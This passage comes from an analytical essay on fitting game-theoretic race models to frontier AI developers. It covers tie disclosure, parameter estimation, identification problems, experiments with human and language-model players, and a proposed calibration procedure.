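Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing quantities than to publishing the existence of a tie. Rivals could use a schedule of chip deliveries to work out how fast a developer could move next year, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous. Publishing exact amounts a year or two late would reduce this risk but make the data less useful for studying a race in progress.

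Privacy matters most for hiring data. If three people moved from Mistral to Anthropic last year, their colleagues could probably name all of them. Statistical agencies often hide counts this small, but doing so here would remove the ties of small developers and keep those of large ones, which would again create artificial hubs. Combining several years of data would protect people with less distortion.

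Competition law limits what developers can tell each other. Until 2023, US guidelines for health care treated exchanges of price and cost data as safe if the data were more than three months old, a third party collected them, and at least five companies contributed to each figure. An average over five companies doesn't show who deals with whom, so it can't be used to map a network. Reporting to a regulator avoids much of this problem, because rivals never see each other's figures.

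The case for disclosure is strongest for shareholdings, control rights and long-term supply contracts. Developers could publish each tie's partner, direction, start and end dates, and approximate size as a broad range, and give the full contracts only to a regulator. Outsiders could then map the money and supply layer without seeing prices. Hiring and informal contact involve people who never agreed to be mapped, so researchers should collect those data in confidence and publish only totals.

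## How could a race model be fitted to observed ties?

Fitting a race model to frontier developers means replacing its invented network and assumed numbers with measured ones. Nobody can do this fully today. Some of the numbers can't be observed, and a model that reproduced everything developers have done so far could still be wrong, because very different models would reproduce it equally well. But a modeller can run the model on many plausible networks, report how much the outcomes vary, and check its predictions against later events.

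### Which parameters have observable stand-ins?

The network model of Cimpeanu and colleagues needs eight numbers besides the network itself.

| Parameter | Observable stand-in | Is an estimate possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of an unsafe developer (s) | How much sooner a developer could release a model without its safety work | Roughly, from internal schedules |
| Cost of safety (c) | Spending on safety staff and on computing for safety tests | Roughly, if developers disclose it |
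| Market income (b) | Revenue from AI models | Yes for listed companies, less reliably for others |
| Prize (B) | Market value beyond what present business can justify | Poorly, because share prices reflect much else |
| Length of the race (W) | Number of model releases before somebody wins | Only as a forecast |
| Chance of detection (q) | Share of safety failures that become public | Only if auditors also count the hidden ones |
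| Chance of disaster (r) | Rates of lesser accidents, or experts' guesses | No |
| Strength of imitation (β) | How often developers adopt a more successful rival's practices | Indirectly in the laboratory, hardly at all for companies |

The speed advantage from skipping safety work depends on the developer's schedule. If a developer trains a model for eight months and then spends four on safety work, skipping that work makes it 1.5 times as fast (12/8). But companies rarely publish such schedules. Some safety work also runs alongside training, and skipping it would save money but no time.

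Estimates of the chance of disaster differ so much that they fall in different regions of the model, so the choice of estimate largely determines the result. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, takes 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses 25 percent as a lower case. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures don't all refer to the same kind of disaster. Still, if unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, 75 percent falls in the dilemma zone and the others fall below it. Below that zone, developers themselves earn more if they all play unsafe.

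### Why a good fit proves little

An outsider who sees four developers all working carefully can't tell whether each competes with the other three and the risk of disaster is 0.85, or whether one is a hub, the other three compete only with it, and the risk is 0.5. In both cases, if a developer other than the hub tried unsafe play, it would earn less than the rivals it watches, so it would go back to safe play. But if the three developers around the hub began to compete with each other, unsafe play could spread, because it earns more than safe play on a complete network when the risk is 0.5.

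Economists call this an identification problem because the observations don't single out one set of parameters. Payoffs have the same problem. If every payoff were ten times as large and β a tenth as large, every developer would copy its neighbours with the same probability. We can therefore estimate the product of β and the payoffs from behaviour, but not how much money is at stake.

Gan's model has a similar product. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. A lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the gains for all of them. Gan assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research, then sets the effect of an early finish on the odds to produce that result. With the prize at half of the total value at stake, a year's head start has to multiply a lab's odds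 against a rival by about 2.5. If the prize were only a quarter of the value, a year's head start that multiplied the odds by six would fit equally well.

The same behaviour can also have different causes. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 75 percent, competition for the prize explains about 65 percent of the extra danger from racing. At 25 percent, it explains only 44 percent, and most of the extra danger arises because each lab ignores the risk it imposes on the others. Both figures are averages, since the split depends on which cause the calculation removes first. The labs spend 50 percent of their computing on research in both versions, so watching them would not show whether a policy should target the prize or the risk that labs ignore.

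A failed fit can be more informative than a successful one. Gan finds that if the probability of catastrophe were below about 12 percent and the rest of the model were unchanged, no value for the effect of an early finish would make labs choose 50 percent. If the 50 percent were measured, this result would be evidence against combining such a low probability with the rest of the model. But the 50 percent is an assumption, so the result rules out nothing about real labs.

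Even full knowledge of the parameters might not be enough to predict what developers will do, because a model can have more than one equilibrium. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* plan ahead, and their strategies are in equilibrium when neither firm gains by changing its own strategy alone. In one worked example, constant racing is an equilibrium when the paper's measure of risk is at most 1, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium when it is at least 0.5, so both are equilibria at 0.9. At that level, a firm whose rival always races gets 0.3448 units of profit if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down, so it races, although both firms would be better off if they both showed restraint.

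Which equilibrium the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If developers slow down over the following year, a modeller who ignores expectations might wrongly conclude that the risk had risen or the prize had shrunk.

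Data from many comparable races would help to separate these explanations. Cimpeanu and colleagues could average 250 simulated runs for each type of scale-free network, but there is only one real AI race to observe, and it isn't over. They suggest that their approach also applies to patent races and drug development, where a researcher could find many finished races. Fitting the model to those first would test whether the method can predict known outcomes, though a method that works for drugs might not work for AI.

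### How people race

Experiments can at least test the assumptions about behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 of them completed the study. Each played one race against a stranger for a prize worth £2. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Players could see their rival's last move, earnings, position and accumulated risk.

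The treatments set the maximum risk of losing everything at 10, 60 or 90 percent. From the second round on, the average share of unsafe moves was 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent in both of the other treatments. This difference is hard to interpret because the researchers added the 10 percent treatment later and recruited a different mix of people for it. South Africans made up 69 percent of its participants, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. When the researchers allowed for nationality and other differences, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

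A rival's last move mattered more. If a player has a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe after a round in which both played safe, the main regression implies the following chances for players who are level in the race.

| Last round | Chance of an unsafe move |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 50% (assumed) |
| Only the player unsafe | 46% |
| Only the rival unsafe | 65% |
| Both unsafe | 70% |

The second row doesn't fit the imitation rule well. A player who was unsafe against a safe rival earned 2.4 points in that round, while the rival earned 0.6. Someone who copies whoever earns more should stick with unsafe play, but participants were no more likely to play unsafe after such a round than after one in which both were safe. They seem to have responded to the rival's behaviour rather than its earnings.

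These are associations, and a second regression gave weaker evidence for them. It allowed for lasting differences between pairs, and the effect of the rival's last move narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response may therefore come from pairs that often played unsafe throughout.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the study its title, is weaker still. After a round in which both players were safe, being one step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to about 57 percent. After a round in which only the player had been unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to make another unsafe move, so a simple rule that players take more risks when behind would not fit both cases.

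### How language models race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table compares people and three of the models with the predictions of an evolutionary model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players strongly tend to copy successful strategies.

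| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Evolutionary model, strong imitation | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |

Players with similar averages can play very differently. GPT-5.4-nano is close to the human average, but its rival's last move barely predicts its next one, whereas for people it is the best predictor. People's play was also more varied. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns and found human races in all of them, while at least 93 percent of the races by Claude Opus 5 and by Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two.

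The study also ran 180 races with three to five players, using two OpenAI models. Adding rivals did not consistently change how often the models played unsafe. GPT-5-nano did so 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. These were small pilots with ten races per setting, and the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed with the number of players. They don't test Han and colleagues' prediction that more rivals make safe play harder to sustain.

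The models may not always have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not test the larger models this way. Instructions that described a company's executive as fond of risk instead of cautious also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, while people's own appetite for risk barely predicted how they played. Language models are therefore a poor source of parameters for companies, though they are a cheap way to try out an experiment.

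### What this means for the imitation rule

The human experiment supports the idea that competitors react to each other, but participants changed strategy during the race. It therefore gives much less support to the network model's rule, in which a developer keeps one strategy for the whole race, copies neighbours that earn more, and never tries anything new.

The strength of imitation, β, looks wrong too. The network model sets it to 1, but the human data fit best with 0.01, if people also experiment at random 5 percent of the time. The two values can be roughly compared, even though the prizes differ, because the network model divides its prize by the number of rounds. This puts scores on a similar scale, with two safe players scoring 59 in the experiment and 51 in the network model. With the lower β, someone who sees a neighbour score 50 points more has a 62 percent chance of copying that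 neighbour.

Even the lower value is inferred, because each participant played only one race and so could not see which strategies did well and adopt one for the next. A small β also pulls the model's predictions towards the middle, where the human averages happen to lie. Neither study put players on a network, so the claim that developers copy the rivals they compete with remains untested.

### A procedure in six steps

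1. Choose a layer for each role. The prize belongs on a complete network of the developers close enough to win, and the market income on the weighted customer network. The evidence on imitation is so thin that a modeller should try several versions, such as the hiring layer, the joint-work layer and one in which every developer watches every other.
2. Give each tie a probability, using a method such as Newman's for combining unreliable reports. Unknown ties, such as hiring among Chinese developers, should get a wide range of probabilities instead of a zero.
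3. Draw thousands of networks from these probabilities. Ties that rest on the same report should appear or disappear together.
4. Draw the parameters as well, with the chance of disaster ranging from 5 to 75 percent. Run the model several times on every draw, once with earnings added up across ties and once with earnings averaged.
5. Report the range of outcomes and what drives it. If safe play wins in 60 percent of runs, readers need to know whether the ties, the parameters or chance made the difference.
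6. Publish predictions before the events they concern, and compare them with a simple alternative, for example that every developer carries on as before.

A suitable event for the last step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Nvidia and five of the twelve developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories promised internal safety controls and independent audits but no limit on speed. Gan's model implies that the accord won't slow the race. If the accord led labs to raise the share of computing they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would also raise the share they use for research from 50 to 75 percent. The danger would still fall, but by less than if the research share had stayed at 50 percent.

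Under an imitation model, by contrast, if the signatories became more careful and did well, developers that watch them, perhaps Microsoft and Mistral, should become more careful too. Checking either prediction requires data that labs don't publish, and the accord doesn't require them to publish the audit results.

### One missing tie

The hub example shows why the procedure needs many networks rather than only the most likely one. The safe hub earns 52.8 with two ties and turns unsafe, but a third tie to another safe firm raises its earnings to 103.8 and keeps it safe. If a researcher misses that third tie, the model predicts an unsafe industry instead of a safe one.

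If the evidence gives the third tie a 70 percent probability, the predicted chance that everyone ends up safe is also 70 percent. Suppose instead that the hub has two possible extra ties, each to a safe rival and each with a probability of 50 percent, and that either one would keep it safe. If the ties are independent, the hub has a 75 percent chance of staying safe. If both depend on the same news report, they are either both real or both false, and the chance drops to 50 percent.

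The missing tie reverses the outcome only when the chance of disaster is between about 0.31 and 0.65. The hub turns unsafe below that range and stays safe above it, whether it has two ties or three. Knowing which side of the range the industry is on would therefore be more useful than finding the tie, though finding the tie is much easier.

The assumptions about how developers judge success and about the value of β matter as much as the data. If developers judge success by average earnings per tie, the hub turns unsafe at a risk of 0.5 whether or not the third tie exists. With the laboratory value of β, when the unsafe firm compares itself with the hub, the third tie only raises the chance that it copies the hub from 44 to 57 percent.

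### Adapting the model to twelve developers

Developers differ greatly in size, so a modeller has to weight ties as well as count them. Suppose the three-tie hub's rivalries with the two safe firms are each worth half as much as its rivalry with the unsafe firm. The hub then earns 52.8, the same as the two-tie hub, and turns unsafe. It stays safe only if its rivalry with each safe firm is worth at least 72 percent as much as its rivalry with the unsafe one.

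The predictions also depend on which developers are included. In Gan's model, each lab spends 11 percent of its computing on research when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the maximum the model allows, when there are four. These figures come from a version in which the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger instead, new labs can lead the others to slow down. Deciding whether Mistral or Zhipu is in the race could therefore change the prediction more than any single tie.

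Chance affects outcomes more among twelve developers than among a thousand. If each starts out safe or unsafe at random, the share of safe developers typically differs from half by about 14 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a population of 1,000. If one developer on a complete network starts out safe, the rest start out unsafe, and they copy each other purely at random, the safe strategy has a 1 in 12 chance of spreading to everyone, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the larger population. Averaging over many simulations hides this variation, so results from a fitted model should include how often each outcome occurs.

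Replacing imitation with forward-looking choice could overturn the hub result. The three-tie hub stays safe because it earns more than the neighbour it might copy. But if it compared its own options, it would see that it could earn 189.45 by playing unsafe instead of 103.8 by playing safe, at least until its rivals reacted. At any risk below about 0.66, unsafe play earns more on every tie whatever the rival does, so a developer that takes its rivals' behaviour as given would play unsafe however many ties it had.

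A more farsighted hub might still choose safety. If it expects its three rivals to copy it, its payoff is 153 if everyone is safe and 114.75 if everyone is unsafe. The prediction therefore depends on how the hub expects others to respond. In Gan's model, the other labs follow only partly. When one of the three labs cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the danger falls by 27 percent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. In the long races modelled by Cimpeanu and colleagues, by contrast, one hub committed to safety usually leads all the other developers to choose safety too.

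Real developers also make and break ties, but some kinds more freely than others. Anthropic can leave its computing contract with xAI, but it can't decide that xAI is no longer a rival. A realistic model could let developers choose their suppliers and partners but keep the competition layer fixed unless a company enters, merges or drops out. It would also have to account for careful developers choosing careful partners, which could look like imitation in the data.

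None of these changes helps without a measurable definition of unsafe conduct. The network model treats speed and carelessness as one choice, but Gan separates them and lets labs spend more on safety while racing faster, so a single label would misclassify those labs. A modeller could count a release as unsafe if the developer hadn't finished the tests that its own published policy required. Two people who didn't know the race model's predictions could judge each release independently, and the modeller could record speed separately, for instance as the time between releases. Judging developers only by their own policies would favour those that promise little, so the measure would also need a minimum set of tests common to all developers.

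### Do thought experiments need calibration?

Supporters of simple race models can argue that the models don't need calibration to serve their purpose. Cimpeanu and colleagues turn to modelling because data on AI development are scarce and its course is hard to predict. A thought experiment can show that something is possible. One consistent example in which a safe hub wins refutes the claim that competition always drives out safety, even if no real company resembles the hub. Models can also show researchers what to measure. Nobody would have a reason to ask whether developers judge themselves by total or average earnings if the simulations hadn't shown how much the results depend on it.

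This defence fails once a model is used to support advice. Cimpeanu and colleagues call for a careful study of the real network, yet they already recommend making it more uneven. That advice depends on earnings adding up across ties, and could do harm if it concentrated power. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that there have been few attempts to quantify what proposed AI regulations would achieve. For mixed groups of people and AI systems, it recommends models calibrated with data from experiments and the field. The same standard makes sense for models of races between companies.

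Even without exact numbers, a policy recommendation can be reasonable if it stays the same across all the networks, parameters and rules of behaviour that the evidence allows. Making the network more uneven doesn't meet that condition. Gan's finding that a limit on all labs works much better than restraint by one is more promising, since it holds at each of the three levels of restraint that Gan compares. But all three comparisons come from one model with three identical labs, so the finding still needs testing with unequal developers and other rules of behaviour.
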